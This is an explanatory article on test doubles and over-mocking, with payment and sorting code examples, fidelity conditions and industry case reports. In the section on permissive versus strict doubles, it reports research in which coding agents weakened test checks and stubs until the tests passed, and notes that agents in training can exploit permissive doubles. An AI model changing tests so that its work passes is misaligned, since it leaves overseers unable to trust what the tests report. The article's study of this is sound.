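# Test doubles and the false confidence of over-mocking, in software testing and in agent training

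## What test doubles are and why programmers use them

A test double is software that replaces a real dependency, such as a database or a payment service, while programmers test the code that relies on it. The name comes from the stunt double in film. Doubles make tests fast and cheap to run, but a double behaves the way its writer believes the real service behaves, so the tests can all pass while the program fails with the real service. Programmers call it over-mocking when a test suite replaces so much that passing is only weak evidence that the program works. The problem now also arises in training AI agents (language models that act by calling software tools), because developers train them against simulated versions of those tools.

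### A payment program and its stand-in

Trenk and Bly, in *Test Doubles*, a chapter on testing practice at Google, use the example of an online shop that takes credit card payments. In Python, their program comes to a few lines:

```python
class PaymentProcessor:
    def __init__(self, card_service):
        self.card_service = card_service

    def make_payment(self, card, amount):
        if card.expired:
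            return False
        return self.card_service.charge(card, amount)
```

If the card has expired, `make_payment` returns `False` and does nothing else. Otherwise it passes the card and the amount to the card service, an outside company's system that moves the money, and returns the service's answer. A programmer can check this code by writing a test, a small program that runs the code with known inputs and compares the result with the correct one. A unit test checks one small piece of code, called the code under test. Here the code under test is `PaymentProcessor`, and the card service is its dependency.

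A test that used the real card service would charge a real card on every run. The way around this is in the first method, `__init__`, which runs when the shop creates a `PaymentProcessor`. It receives the card service from outside instead of creating one itself, an arrangement that programmers call dependency injection. The live shop passes in an object that connects to the card company. A test passes in any other object that has a `charge` method, and the payment code runs unchanged:

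```python
live_processor = PaymentProcessor(RealCardService())
test_processor = PaymentProcessor(DecliningStub())
```

If `__init__` had created the real service itself, a test in a language like Java could not easily have replaced it, and someone would have had to rewrite the class first. In Python and JavaScript, as Trenk and Bly note, a test can avoid that rewrite by overwriting a single function while the program runs.

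The double can be much smaller than the thing it replaces. A card company's real interface might offer refunds, disputes and monthly statements, but a double for this program needs only `charge`. The double also need not behave exactly like the original, though how closely it does (its fidelity) matters a great deal.

### Five kinds of double

The most widely cited vocabulary for test doubles comes from *Test Double Patterns*, a chapter of *xUnit Test Patterns* (Meszaros, 2007). Its five terms classify doubles by what the test uses them for.

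A dummy only fills a gap. In a test of the expired-card rule, `make_payment` returns before it reaches the card service, so an empty value will do:

```python
processor = PaymentProcessor(None)
assert processor.make_payment(EXPIRED_CARD, 500) == False
```

An `assert` makes the test fail if the statement after it is false. Martin (2014), in *The Little Mocker*, recommends using an empty value as a dummy because any attempt to use it crashes the test, so the programmer learns that the dependency matters.

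A stub returns answers that the programmer fixed in advance. For this and the remaining kinds, only the double's `charge` method is worth showing:

```python
def charge(self, card, amount):
    return False
```

This stub declines every card, so a test can check what the shop does after a refusal. Meszaros calls a stub a responder if it returns valid answers, and a saboteur if it returns bad values or raises errors. Replacing `return False` with `raise TimeoutError` makes this one a saboteur. A test that used it would show that `make_payment` in the program above doesn't handle a card service that fails to reply, so the error would pass to the rest of the shop's code.

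A spy is a stub that also keeps a record:

```python
def charge(self, card, amount):
    self.calls.append((card, amount))
    return True
```

After the payment code runs, the test can check that the list `calls` contains exactly one charge, for the right card and amount.

A mock, in the strict sense, does the checking itself. The programmer gives it the expected call before the run starts, and it compares each call on arrival:

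```python
def charge(self, card, amount):
    assert (card, amount) == self.expected
    self.called = True
    return True
```

A mock fails the test as soon as the code makes a wrong call, at the point in the program where the call happened. A spy lets the run finish, so the test can check all the calls together. If the payment code never calls `charge`, the mock's `assert` line never runs, so the test needs to end by checking that `called` is true. When a test expects several calls, what Meszaros calls a "strict" mock also fails if they come in the wrong order, while a "lenient" mock accepts them out of order.

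A fake is a working implementation, only simpler than the real one:

```python
def charge(self, card, amount):
    if amount > self.credit[card]:
        return False
    self.credit[card] -= amount
    return True
```

Here `credit` is an in-memory table of each card's remaining credit. If two payments of 600 are made on a card with a limit of 1,000, the fake accepts the first and declines the second, without the programmer having to script either answer. The usual example of a fake is a database that keeps its records in memory instead of on disk.

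Martin describes a stub as a kind of dummy, a spy as a kind of stub, and a mock as a kind of spy. A fake is different because it contains business rules. Fakes can grow until they need their own tests. Martin, who prefers stubs and spies, had not written a fake in over thirty years. Trenk and Bly think a fake is often the best choice when a test can't use the real service.

Few programmers keep to these definitions. In *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies*, Meszaros compared the terms in other books and papers and found that what he calls a stub was also called a "fake", a "dummy" and a "mock". In everyday speech, "mock" means any double and is also used as a verb. Martin suspects that having only one syllable helped the word spread. Libraries that generate doubles are called mocking frameworks, although programmers use the doubles as stubs at least as readily as they use them to check calls.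 Much of the research on test doubles also uses "mock" in the broad sense.

### Checking the state and checking the calls

Tests also differ in what they check after the code has run, and this difference matters more than the vocabulary. Fowler (2007), in *Mocks Aren't Stubs*, explains it with an order for 50 units of Talisker whisky and a warehouse that has exactly 50 in stock. One version of the test uses a real warehouse object. It fills the order, then checks that the order is filled and that the stock has dropped to zero. Fowler calls this state verification (a state check).

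The other version replaces the warehouse with a mock. The programmer sets the mock to expect two calls, first a check that 50 units are available, which returns "true", and then an instruction to remove them. The mock holds no whisky, so the test has no stock to count. The test passes if the mock receives both calls in that sequence with the right values and the order is then marked as filled. Fowler calls this behaviour verification, and it can also be described as a "call check".

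The payment program allows both. Suppose the card starts with 1,000 of credit in the fake:

```python
# state check, using the fake
processor.make_payment(VALID_CARD, 500)
assert fake.credit[VALID_CARD] == 500

# call check, using the spy
processor.make_payment(VALID_CARD, 500)
assert spy.calls == [(VALID_CARD, 500)]
```

A call check relies on the assumption that a call with these values really produces a payment. Trenk and Bly illustrate this with a sorting program. If a double replaces the sorting routine, nothing sorts the numbers, so the test can confirm that the program called the routine but not that the numbers ended up in order.

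A test that checks calls also depends on how the programmer happened to write the code. Microsoft's *Mocking in Unit Tests* describes a test that requires five calls to a web service. The service later improves so that one call is enough, a programmer correctly simplifies the code, and the test fails.

Still, some requirements are only about the calls a program makes. A cache, for example, stores recent answers so that a program doesn't have to fetch them again. Fowler points out that the cache's state does not show whether it had an answer ready or had to fetch it. The only way to know is to count the fetches. Programmers still disagree about how far to go with mocks. In *Behavior Verification*, Meszaros held that most cases clearly need state checks and some clearly need call checks, but he left open whether every case needs call checks.

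The distinction between stubs and spies is less clear than the terms suggest. Fowler's article includes a double for an email service that stores each message so that the test can count them afterwards. He calls the double a stub and the count a state check, but the double also fits the definition of a spy that he gives a few paragraphs earlier.

### Reasons to replace the real thing

Programmers most commonly use test doubles for speed. Meszaros describes tests of a flight-booking system that each spend several seconds writing to and reading from a database. The seconds add up to minutes, and developers start to run the tests less often. On one project, his team replaced the whole database with tables in memory, and the tests ran 50 times faster. The acceptable delay depends on the number of tests. Trenk and Bly would accept an extra second per test in a suite of five tests but not in a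 suite of 500, where it adds more than eight minutes.

Doubles also make test results repeatable. One of Meszaros's examples is a test of a clock display that should show the word "Midnight" at midnight. The test passes only at midnight if it uses the computer's real clock, but it passes at any hour if it uses a stub that always returns 0:00. Similarly, a test that calls a server over a network can fail because the server is overloaded, even when nothing is wrong with the code. Developers who see enough of these random failures stop trusting the tests and begin to ignore real failures.

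Money and safety would be reason enough to use a test double for the payment program. Each run against the real card service could incur a transaction fee, and a mistake in the test could charge a stranger. The same reasoning applies to Fowler's email example, since no shop wants to email its customers every time it runs its tests.

Test doubles also let programmers test errors that a real service rarely produces. A programmer could wait a long time for a card company's system to break down in the middle of a payment, but a saboteur stub, which is written to fail, produces that failure on every run. Programmers also use doubles when the real dependency doesn't exist yet, because another team is still building it or nobody has decided which database to buy.

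None of these reasons applies to objects such as dates, sums of money and lists, which are quick, free and predictable to use, so Trenk and Bly would use the real ones.

### How much of the system is real

Programmers also sort tests by size, and the clearest way to tell the sizes apart is by what is real in each. Companies use the names differently, but the following is typical.

| Kind of test | What is real | In the payment example |
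|---|---|---|
| Unit test | One small piece of code, sometimes with its simplest neighbours | `PaymentProcessor`, with a double for the card service |
| Component test | One complete part of the system, with doubles for everything outside it | All the code of the shop's payment server, with doubles for the card company and the shop's other servers |
| Integration test | Two or more components and the connection between them | The payment server together with its actual database |
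| End-to-end test | Everything that a user's action sets in motion | A purchase from the click in the browser to the charge on the card |

Even an end-to-end test may include a test double. For the last link, shops commonly use the card company's own test version of its service, which is a double written by people who know the original.

The first and third rows overlap. A unit test that uses real neighbouring objects, as Fowler's first whisky test does, also checks how they work together, and he calls such tests "mini-integration tests". A test that replaces every neighbour loses that benefit. Fowler insists that programmers in either style also need tests of the whole system, and says he has often met teams that added them late and regretted it. Meszaros asks for at least one test without the double, because customers will use the program without it.

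### Where mock objects came from

The strict mock began as a response to a manager's complaint about untidy code. According to *Responsibility Driven Design with Mock Objects* in Methods & Tools, a group of British developers in 1999 kept adding "getters", small methods that expose an object's internal data, only so that their tests had something to inspect. Their manager demanded code without getters. If a test can't inspect an object afterward, one remaining option is to give it a collaborator that does the checking while the code runs.

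Tim Mackinnon, Steve Freeman and Philip Craig presented the technique in 2000 at a conference on Extreme Programming, a method of software development that relies heavily on automated tests. They titled their paper "Endo-Testing" because the checks happen from inside the code. They acknowledged that a mock might itself be wrong, for instance by returning an angle in degrees where the real code uses radians, so programmers would still need larger tests.

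The inventors valued the immediate failure most. In *the end of endotesting*, North recalls a system that was sending a suspect message to an outside partner. The team replaced the partner with a mock that accepted only valid messages, and the failure led them directly to the object at fault among eight connected ones. Libraries such as jMock and EasyMock soon let programmers create mocks in a line or two. A later library, Mockito, dropped the expectations set in advance. It records the calls, and the test checks the record afterwards, which North compares to an aircraft's flight recorder. In Meszaros's vocabulary, a Mockito "mock" is a spy.

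Meszaros had arrived at the idea independently. In the book's *Preface* he describes an early test program that kept a list of expected events, crossed each one off as it arrived, added an error for any event not on the list, and printed whatever remained at the end. Meszaros (2004) already uses "test double" as the general term, but uses "mock object" both for doubles that supply answers and for doubles that observe calls. The 2007 book calls the first kind stubs and the second kind mocks.

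## What a passing test with a double proves

When a test passes with a double, it shows that the code works if the real dependency behaves like the double. It gives no evidence about whether the dependency does behave that way. Programmers easily forget this condition because the person who writes the code usually writes the double too, from the same reading of the documentation. The blog post *Mocking You Mocking Me* calls a mock "a reflection of the limits of your own understanding". If the programmer misreads the documentation, the mistake goes into both the code and the double, and the test still passes.

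### Dollars and cents

Suppose the online shop's programmer believes that the card service counts in dollars. For a $500 order the shop calls `make_payment` with the number 500, and the programmer tests this with a spy that approves every charge:

```python
spy = ApprovingSpy()
processor = PaymentProcessor(spy)
assert processor.make_payment(VALID_CARD, 500) == True
assert spy.calls == [(VALID_CARD, 500)]
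```

Both checks pass, but real payment services often count in cents. According to Stripe's *Supported currencies* documentation, a program has to send 1000 to charge 10 US dollars. Square's *Working with Monetary Amounts* likewise uses 400 for $4.00.

To a service like these, 500 means five dollars. The customer pays $5 for $500 worth of goods, `charge` returns `True`, and the shop ships the order. Stripe refuses charges below 50 cents if the shop's bank account is in dollars, so a $10 order, which the program sends as 10, gets an error. The spy accepts every order, but Stripe rejects whole-dollar orders below $50 and charges a hundredth of the price for orders of $50 or more.

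A more elaborate double wouldn't have helped, because a programmer who thinks in dollars would also fill the payment fake's credit table with dollars, and the state check would pass too. If the programmer discovers the mistake and multiplies every amount by 100, the double will still accept the charges, but Japanese customers will pay a hundred times too much because Stripe counts yen in whole yen.

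The same thing happens when a language model writes both the code and the tests. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that when models generated tests after writing faulty code, the tests tended to repeat the faults. Their fault detection rate was only 14%, significantly lower than for tests the models generated independently of the code. The study covers tests in general, not doubles specifically, but the mechanism is the same, because a single misunderstanding affects both the code and the tests.

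### When a pass carries over

We can state exactly what a double D would have to be like for a passing test to also pass with the real service R. A "call" includes its arguments and the calls that came before it. An "outcome" is whatever the service does in response, including the value it returns, any error it raises and any change in its stored data. A declined card is an ordinary outcome, not a rejection, because a service rejects a call only when the call breaks its rules, as a ten-cent charge does at Stripe.

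A pass carries over if three things are true:

1. D accepts no call that R rejects.
2. For every call that D accepts, D can produce every outcome that R can produce.
3. The tests run the code against each of those outcomes.

The first two are statements about sets. Write A(D) for the calls that D accepts and O(D, c) for the outcomes that D can produce after call c, and likewise for R. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right:

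```
A(D) ⊆ A(R)
O(R, c) ⊆ O(D, c)   for every c in A(D)
```

The double has to be at least as strict as the real service about what it accepts, and it has to return at least as wide a range of responses.

To see why this is enough, follow a live run one call at a time. The program starts from an input that a test has used, so it makes the same first call as in the test. D accepted that call, so R accepts it. R's answer is one that D can also give, and some test ran the program with that answer, so the program's next step is one that a test has already checked. The same reasoning applies to the second call and to every later one, until the live run has matched a run that passed. (The program has to do the same thing whenever it gets the same answers, and the argument covers only the inputs that the tests tried.)

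The second requirement applies to all the doubles in a test suite taken together, because no single stub can meet it for a service with several possible outcomes. A programmer might use one stub that approves the card, another that declines it and a saboteur that times out.

Most programmers stop well before that. Asif, Puerto and colleagues (2026) point out in *MockMaster* that each additional reply takes work to write, so hand-written doubles mostly contain the common, successful ones. Their system generates replies from the service's published specification. It breaks a reply into parts, has a language model suggest values for each, and combines those values into many different replies. It also adds timeouts and server errors, then runs the same test repeatedly with different replies. This still covers only a sample, because a single service can have an enormous number of possible replies.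 Nobody fully meets the third requirement for a sizeable service, so testers have to choose a few outcomes to represent the rest.

### The real service as a subtype of the double

Computer scientists had worked out the same condition for a more general problem, which is when one kind of object can safely take the place of another in a program. The standard answer comes from 1994, from Liskov and Wing, in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*. They call type S a subtype of type T only if every property that one can prove about objects of type T also holds for objects of type S. Their definition includes these rules:

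- The subtype's method must work in every situation in which the supertype's method works (the pre-condition rule).
- Whatever the subtype's method does must be something that the supertype's description allows (the post-condition rule).
- The subtype's method may not raise any error that the supertype's method doesn't raise (the exception rule).

If the double is the supertype and the real service is the subtype, the pre-condition rule becomes the first requirement above, and the other two rules make up the second. So the real service must be a subtype of the double. The tests establish how the program behaves with the double, and the real service replaces it later. Most programmers picture the reverse, because they declare the double in their code as one more version of the card service, which makes the real service look like the original.

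In one of Liskov and Wing's examples, 32-bit integers are not a subtype of 64-bit integers, because some calls that succeed with the larger type would fail with the smaller one. Similarly, if the payment program's double accepts any amount, some charges that succeed in the test would fail with Stripe, which limits most currencies to eight digits, or 999,999.99.

A double can accept the same calls as the real service and still behave differently. A stack and a queue can both have `put` and `get` methods with the same argument types, but a stack returns the newest item first and a queue returns the oldest, so a program that needs a stack would break if it got a queue. Similarly, a type check won't catch cents passed as dollars if both are plain numbers. *Who Tests the Contract Tests*, a post on the programming blog The Code Whisperer, separates the "syntax" of a contract (names, types and possible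 errors) from its "semantics" (how the service behaves). Compilers and other tools can compare the syntax of a double with that of the real service. As of 2020, the post's author knew of no tool that could compare their semantics.

Liskov and Wing's definition covers safety properties ("nothing bad happens") but not liveness properties ("something good eventually happens"). Their model assumes that every call ends, either normally or with a named error. A real card service can leave a call hanging, so a programmer could satisfy every rule in the definition and still have a program that waits forever.

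### Permissive doubles and strict doubles

For Trenk and Bly, a fake has enough fidelity if it returns the same output and makes the same state changes as the real thing, except for differences that can't affect the test. For example, a hash function turns data into a short code. If a test requires only that different data get different codes, a fake can return any distinct codes, provided the real function's contract doesn't promise particular ones. By the same reasoning, a stub that approves every charge is harmless in a test of the expired-card rule, because the program never calls it.

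Fidelity is a single scale, but a double can depart from the real service in two directions, and the consequences are very different.

| | Permissive double | Overly strict double |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | Accepts a ten-cent charge that the real service rejects | Rejects a second charge on a card that the real service would accept |
| Outcomes | Never times out, although the real service sometimes does | Raises an error that the real service never raises |
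| Result | False passes: the test passes and the live program fails | False alarms: the test fails and the live program works |

An overly strict double still meets the subtyping condition, so its passes are trustworthy, but its false alarms waste time. Trenk and Bly's advice on incomplete fakes relies on this. If a fake doesn't support some rare feature, they want it to raise an error as soon as a test uses that feature. A possible false pass then becomes a false alarm, which a programmer will notice.

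False passes, by contrast, draw no attention, and I'd expect this to make doubles more permissive over time.

A programmer who gets a false alarm loosens the double until the test passes, and nobody has a comparable reason to tighten one. Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, found coding agents doing this. They removed the doubles from tests of real projects and asked models and agents to restore them. In one test, the program was supposed to call a method exactly twice. The agent Claude Code first wrote a check for a single call. The correct program failed that check, so the agent changed it to "at least once". The test then passed, but it could no longer detect a third call. In another case, an agent replaced a stub that returned "true" only for one particular combination of arguments with a stub that always returned "true". A permissive double is even worse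 for an agent in training, which can learn to rely on whatever the double wrongly allows.

The most natural check on a stub can miss false passes, which are more dangerous than false alarms. A careful programmer asks whether the real service could ever give the stub's answer, and The Code Whisperer recommends a separate test to confirm that it can. This is enough if the service has only one correct answer to a call. If it has several, the check prevents false alarms from impossible answers, but the tests can still pass when the code mishandles a real answer that no stub gives. To catch those false passes, the programmer has to list the service's possible outcomes and check that the tests include each one. The Code Whisperer suggests imagining a test for each outcome but leaves open whether to write it.

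### Five kinds of wrong assumption

**Argument format and units.** Errors of this kind include passing dollars where the real service expects cents, or exceeding its size limit. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an exam-grading program for which an AI assistant drafted both the code and the tests. Four of its features passed the full test suite and then failed in use, including one that sent a plot from a student's notebook that was too large for the real language-model service.

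A stub keeps no state between calls, so one that always approves will let a customer spend past the card's limit. Trenk and Bly give the example of a database that saves a new item but raises an error if an item with the same ID already exists. A fake can get this right because it keeps state, but it can still be wrong about who else changes the data. In the payment fake, a card's credit falls only when the shop charges it, but real customers also shop elsewhere. Liskov and Wing also have a rule for this: if an object's history always follows some pattern, the history of any subtype must follow it too. They developed the rule with shared objects in mind.

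**Errors and incomplete answers.** The double for the language model in Weber and colleagues' program returned complete replies. The real model hit its length limit and stopped early, and one feature silently produced nothing. Another feature overwrote existing work, but only when the model's reply was empty. The service didn't break down in either case, so a programmer who had added a timeout to the tests would still have missed both problems.

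Tests with doubles can miss faults in timing and in the order of calls. Doubles usually answer at once. Suppose the shop stops waiting after ten seconds and tries again, but the card service completes the first charge in the eleventh second. The customer pays twice, and no test with an instant double will show it. *LLM-based Low-Level Integration Test Generation for Java* (2026) lists invalid sequences of calls among the faults that tests with doubles miss.

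The Code Whisperer's *Surely the Mars Rover Needed Integrated Tests Maybe Not* works through an ordering problem in code for an imaginary lander. The lander detaches its parachute when it senses a sharp deceleration, which it treats as a landing, but the parachute's opening also causes a sharp deceleration. In the test, the mock parachute can be detached at any time, whereas the real parachute code raises an error if the lander is still in the air. Once the programmer makes the double raise that error, further tests with doubles reveal the fault, and the solution is to check the altitude first. So tests with doubles can reveal an integration fault without an integration test, but only if someone asks when the real parachute code would raise an error.

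**Drift.** An assumption can be correct when the programmer writes the double and become wrong when the service changes, while the tests keep passing. Trenk and Bly warn that this happens to fakes that have no tests of their own. One remedy is a contract test, which runs the same checks against the double and the real service. Updating a double from general knowledge is risky. Stripe still represents a charge of 5 Icelandic krónur as 500 so that existing programs keep working, even though the króna no longer has a smaller unit. A programmer who knew only about the currency might reasonably introduce an error by changing the double to count in whole krónur, as Stripe does with yen.

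### How much a pass should change one's mind

A pass with a double is still evidence, and we can measure its strength with Bayes' rule. Suppose, using invented figures, that 800 of 1,000 programs like the shop's use the card service correctly and 200 don't. Before any test, the probability that a given program is right is 0.8. A test suite with doubles passes 99% of the right programs, because tests occasionally fail even when the program is correct. It also passes 95% of the wrong ones, because most of their faults lie in assumptions that the double shares.

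That makes 792 right programs and 190 wrong ones among the 982 that pass:

```
P(right | pass) = (0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.95)
                = 0.792 / 0.982
                ≈ 0.81
```

The pass raised the probability from 0.80 to 0.81. Suppose an integration test also passes 99% of the right programs but only 20% of the wrong ones. It passes 792 right programs and 40 wrong ones, so the probability that a passing program is right is 792/832, or about 0.95.

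A correct program passes each test 99% of the time, but a wrong program passes the suite with doubles 95% of the time and the integration test 20% of the time. The strength of a pass is the pass rate for correct programs divided by the pass rate for wrong ones, which is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, for the suite with doubles and 0.99/0.2, or about 4.95, for the integration test.

A failure on the suite with doubles would be more informative than a pass. The suite fails 8 right programs and 10 wrong ones, so a failure lowers the probability that a program uses the card service correctly from 0.80 to 0.44. The suite may also be very good at finding faults in the shop's own logic, such as a mistake in the expired-card rule, which this calculation doesn't cover.

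Running many tests with the same doubles doesn't make up for the weakness of each test, because their results aren't independent. A test with an amount of 700 uses the same double as the test with 500, and the double is wrong about the unit in both. If the results were independent, 39 passes at a ratio of 1.04 would be about as strong as one pass of the integration test. But suppose that 188 of the 190 wrong programs that passed did so because of an assumption built into their doubles. A thousand more tests with the same doubles could at best expose the other two, which would raise the probability from 0.807 to 0.808.

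Shared assumptions can hide defects from a large test suite even without doubles. The most serious defect in Weber and colleagues' grading program made changes to one exam appear in another. It came from a hidden assumption about how the program identified questions, and several hundred tests passed despite it before a person noticed it on the screen.

### Why line coverage doesn't reveal the problem

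Programmers often judge a test suite by its line coverage, the percentage of the program's lines that run during the tests. For `make_payment`, one test with an expired card and one with a valid card are enough to reach 100%, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the card service's behaviour the code has been tested against. The line that sends dollars instead of cents runs without failing a test because the double accepts the amount. The program also has no code to handle a card service that fails to reply, and coverage doesn't count missing code.

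Asif and colleagues illustrate this with a program for a shop that rents out beach equipment. The program asks a weather service for a forecast, refuses the rental if there is a storm warning or dangerous wind, and otherwise checks its stock. Just before it confirms the rental, a final safety check stops the program with an error if the forecast contains anything but sun or cloud. Three sets of replies from the doubles cover every line of code in the example: a storm, calm weather with nothing in stock, and calm weather with enough in stock. None of them includes a sunny day with light wind and dangerous surf, which would pass the first weather check and crash the program at the last one. A comment in the example suggests that the weather service may have added "high surf" in an update, in which case the original double could not have included it.

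On all ten services tested, MockMaster exposed more distinct failures than test generation that used either hand-written doubles or the live services, even though line coverage was about the same on seven of them. On one service, it exposed 22 failures instead of 7. Some of the failures may come from replies that the specification allows but the service doesn't currently give. These are false alarms for today's service, but they could become real failures after an update.

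Coverage has some value when the programmer's understanding is correct. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that when language models generated tests from bug-free code, the tests' coverage correlated moderately with how well they detected bugs. When the models started from buggy code, coverage did not reliably indicate whether the tests would find the bug. In one case, the code compared two different kinds of text object in a way that always gives "false". The model took this for the intended behaviour and wrote a test that required it. Similarly, if a programmer wrongly believes that the card service counts in dollars, every test they add to raise coverage will require the program to send dollars.

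## Case reports from software companies and accident inquiries

Google's engineers relied on mocking frameworks for several years before many of them moved away from mocking. Trenk and Bly recall that the frameworks seemed to suit every testing problem when Google first started using them. To test with a real object, a programmer may have to build several other objects it depends on, and each of those may need more, whereas a framework supplies a double in one line of code.

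The tests were easy to write, but they needed constant upkeep and rarely found bugs. Much of the upkeep came from repetition, because each test specified how its doubles should behave, and these specifications stopped matching the real code.

The complaint about bugs is harder to interpret. Trenk and Bly give no figures, and a test suite can also find few bugs because the code has few. But two examples in their chapter show how a test can run for years without being able to find many bugs.

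### A payment test and a sorting test

The first example is a test named `creditCardIsCharged`. Here it is in Python instead of Java, with shorter names:

```python
card_server = Mock()
transactions = Mock()
card_server.is_available.return_value = True
transactions.begin.return_value = transaction
card_server.start.return_value = True
card_server.pay.return_value = False
transactions.end.return_value = True

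processor = PaymentProcessor(card_server, transactions)
processor.process_payment(card, 500)
card_server.pay.assert_called_with(transaction, card, 500)
```

Five lines set the doubles' answers, one for each step the payment code happens to take. The last line checks that the code called `pay` with the right values. Readers can't tell why any of the five answers is there unless they know how `process_payment` works inside. Like Microsoft's web-service test, this test also fails if a programmer correctly merges the steps into one call.

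The scripted answer for `pay` is `False`. The other scripted answers use `True` for success, so `False` presumably means the payment failed. The test, `creditCardIsCharged`, passes anyway because it never checks the result.

Trenk and Bly rewrite it without the scripted answers:

```python
processor = PaymentProcessor(card_server, transactions)
processor.process_payment(card, 500)
assert card_server.most_recent_charge(card) == 500
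```

In this version, `card_server` is either a fake or a private copy of the real server that the test starts and stops. If the payment fails, the test finds no charge and fails too. The programmer can also rearrange the steps inside `process_payment` without changing the test.

A fake can still be wrong if its writer confuses dollars with cents. Google's rule is that the team that owns a real service should also write its fake, and following this rule matters at least as much as choosing a fake over a stub.

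The second example is the sorting program already mentioned, which can use either of two methods, quicksort or bubble sort. One test checks the result and the other checks the call:

```python
# state check
sorter = NumberSorter(quicksort, bubble_sort)
assert sorter.sort_numbers([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]

# call check
sorter = NumberSorter(mock_quicksort, mock_bubble_sort)
sorter.sort_numbers([3, 1, 2])
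mock_quicksort.sort.assert_called_with([3, 1, 2])
```

The call check passes even if the real quicksort is broken, or if the program calls quicksort, discards the result and returns the numbers in their original order. It fails if a programmer switches to bubble sort, even though the numbers would still come out sorted. Some people at Google call tests like this "change-detector tests" because they fail whenever the code changes, whether or not it still works.

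The one legitimate use of the call check is to test a requirement that the program use quicksort. Bubble sort is very slow on long lists, and a state check on three numbers doesn't show which method produced the answer.

Google now prefers to use real implementations in tests, and usually uses a fake when a substitute is needed, though practice varies widely between teams. One drawback is that a bug in a shared component can make the tests of many other programs fail at once. Trenk and Bly welcome these failures, because the programs wouldn't work in production either. Google can split its tests across many servers and trace a failure to the change that caused it, so realistic tests are probably more practical there than at a company without those tools.

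### Mocks that nobody updated

Two Google engineers, Augie Fackler and Nathaniel Manista, had described the same problem in more detail some years earlier, in a 2012 PyCon talk about testing Google Code, which hosted other people's software projects. *tl;dw* (Batchelder, 2012) summarises the talk. The project had taken about 50 engineer-years of work, and the median engineer stayed two years. It had few automated tests in its early days. One inherited suite took a whole afternoon to run, and a person had to read through the output.

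In 2009 a new group of engineers, who didn't understand the existing code, began to require tests for everything they added or changed. Each engineer wrote their own mocks, so a single component could have many. When the component changed, somebody had to find and update every mock of it, which didn't always happen. In Batchelder's words, "Tests would pass, then the product would break on deploy."

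This connects Google's two complaints. Mocks that need constant upkeep and don't get it stop matching the code they replace, and a test suite full of such mocks misses bugs.

The team first tried to fill the gaps with tests that operated the whole system through a web browser. These tests were slow, sometimes failed because of timing, and were hard to diagnose when they failed. The team eventually settled on one shared fake for each expensive outside service and real code for everything else. They kept whole-system tests for the main things a user does and used smaller tests for unusual cases.

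Fackler and Manista worked at the same company as Trenk and Bly, so the two accounts are not independent. Cash App's *Mocking isn't evil, but avoid it anyway* comes from a different company, but it is one engineer's unsigned advice rather than binding policy. The engineer objects to tests that give a class a mock of every dependency and then check which methods the class called. Programmers who reorganise a few classes can spend longer repairing the mocks than making the change. The engineer recommends testing a whole service through its public interface, with fakes only where the service talks to databases and other services.

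Cash App's engineer still thinks a mock is fine for checking that a program sent a message to another system, but now rarely uses mocks and writes small fakes instead. The engineer's objection is that programmers who reach for mocks tend to end up testing implementation details.

### The case for mocks

Trenk and Bly call a preference for real objects "classical" testing and a preference for mocks "mockist" testing. Mockists defend their preference with a different idea of what a mock is for. In *Mock Roles, not Objects*, Freeman, Mackinnon and colleagues (2004) presented mocks as an extension of test-driven development, in which programmers write each test before the code it tests, and as a support for good object-oriented design. Freeman and Mackinnon had helped to introduce mock objects in 2000.

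Gojko (2009) reports in *Mocks are not about isolation but about responsibilities* how Freeman explained the method at a conference session. Suppose a programmer writing the shop's ordering code needs an object to take payments, but none exists yet. The programmer writes a mock that specifies which calls the missing object should receive. Someone then builds that object and finds out what it needs in turn, and the process repeats until the program reaches something external. Freeman argues that an interface lists the methods a programmer can call but not when or how to call them, and that a mock's expectations supply this information.

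At the edge of the program, the mocking stops. Freeman's rule was that "you should only mock what you own". The team defines an interface in its own terms, writes a small adapter that translates between that interface and the outside service, and tests the adapter with the real service. For the shop, the adapter might be:

```python
class CardGateway:
    def __init__(self, card_service):
        self.card_service = card_service

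    def charge_dollars(self, card, dollars):
        return self.card_service.charge(card, dollars * 100)
```

Tests of the ordering code replace `CardGateway` with a mock. The team decided that the gateway takes dollars, so a mock that expects 500 can't have the wrong unit. All the team's assumptions about the card company are now in the last line, where an integration test of the gateway could catch a mistake about cents.

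Needham (2009), in *TDD*, describes how programmers often break the rule when they use Hibernate, a Java library for storing objects in a database. They mock the library's `EntityManager` and check that their code calls certain methods on it. They don't know which calls are correct, so the test only checks that the code matches their guess.

The rule is a good answer to one of Google's complaints, that nothing guarantees a stub behaves like the service it replaces. It moves assumptions about outside services to a place where a test with the real service can check them. Trenk and Bly recommend almost the same arrangement. If nobody offers a fake for an outside service, they suggest wrapping all the calls to it in one class and writing a fake of that class. The two camps also largely agree about which calls to check. Freeman would mock calls that change the outside world and stub calls that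 only retrieve information, and Google advises checking only calls to functions that change something.

It helps less with drift inside a program. The mocks at Google Code seem to have imitated the project's own components as well as outside services, and a team can let mocks of its own components go out of date. In the 2018 talk *Please don't mock me*, Searls, the maintainer of a JavaScript mocking library, gives an invented example. A program reserves seats by calling a function, owned by the same team, with an itinerary, a seat and a price. The function's maintainer changes it to expect the price before the seat. The program's test uses a mock that still accepts the old order, so the test passes while production breaks.

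Searls says an additional integration test is necessary to check that the real parts fit together, and that one is typically enough. *Mock Roles* and its defenders therefore do not claim that a suite of mocks will show that a program works, and a team that adopts the mocks without the integration tests has left out a necessary part of the method.

Searls also objects to the word "over-mocking" because he thinks it implies that mocking is safe up to some limit. In the same example, two programmers disagree about mocks and compromise by replacing half the dependencies. A real dependency then changes its seat format from "23A" to "23 A", and the test fails even though the code it is meant to check doesn't depend on the format. Soon afterwards, one of the mocks doesn't catch the swapped arguments, and the test passes when it should fail. Searls would rather replace all the dependencies or none,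 and decide in advance what should make the test fail.

That is a reasonable objection to counting mocks. Over-mocking is still a problem, though, because a suite made entirely of isolated tests would give little evidence about whether the program works. Searls includes an integration test for that reason.

The dispute over upkeep is less settled. Searls considers difficulty in mocking useful information when the code belongs to the team, because such code is usually hard to use as well and the team can redesign it. He considers the difficulty useless when the code belongs to someone else, which is another reason to put an adapter around that code. Trenk and Bly reply, in effect, that this asks too much, because mockist testing requires engineers to follow strict design guidelines and most engineers at Google didn't naturally write code that way.

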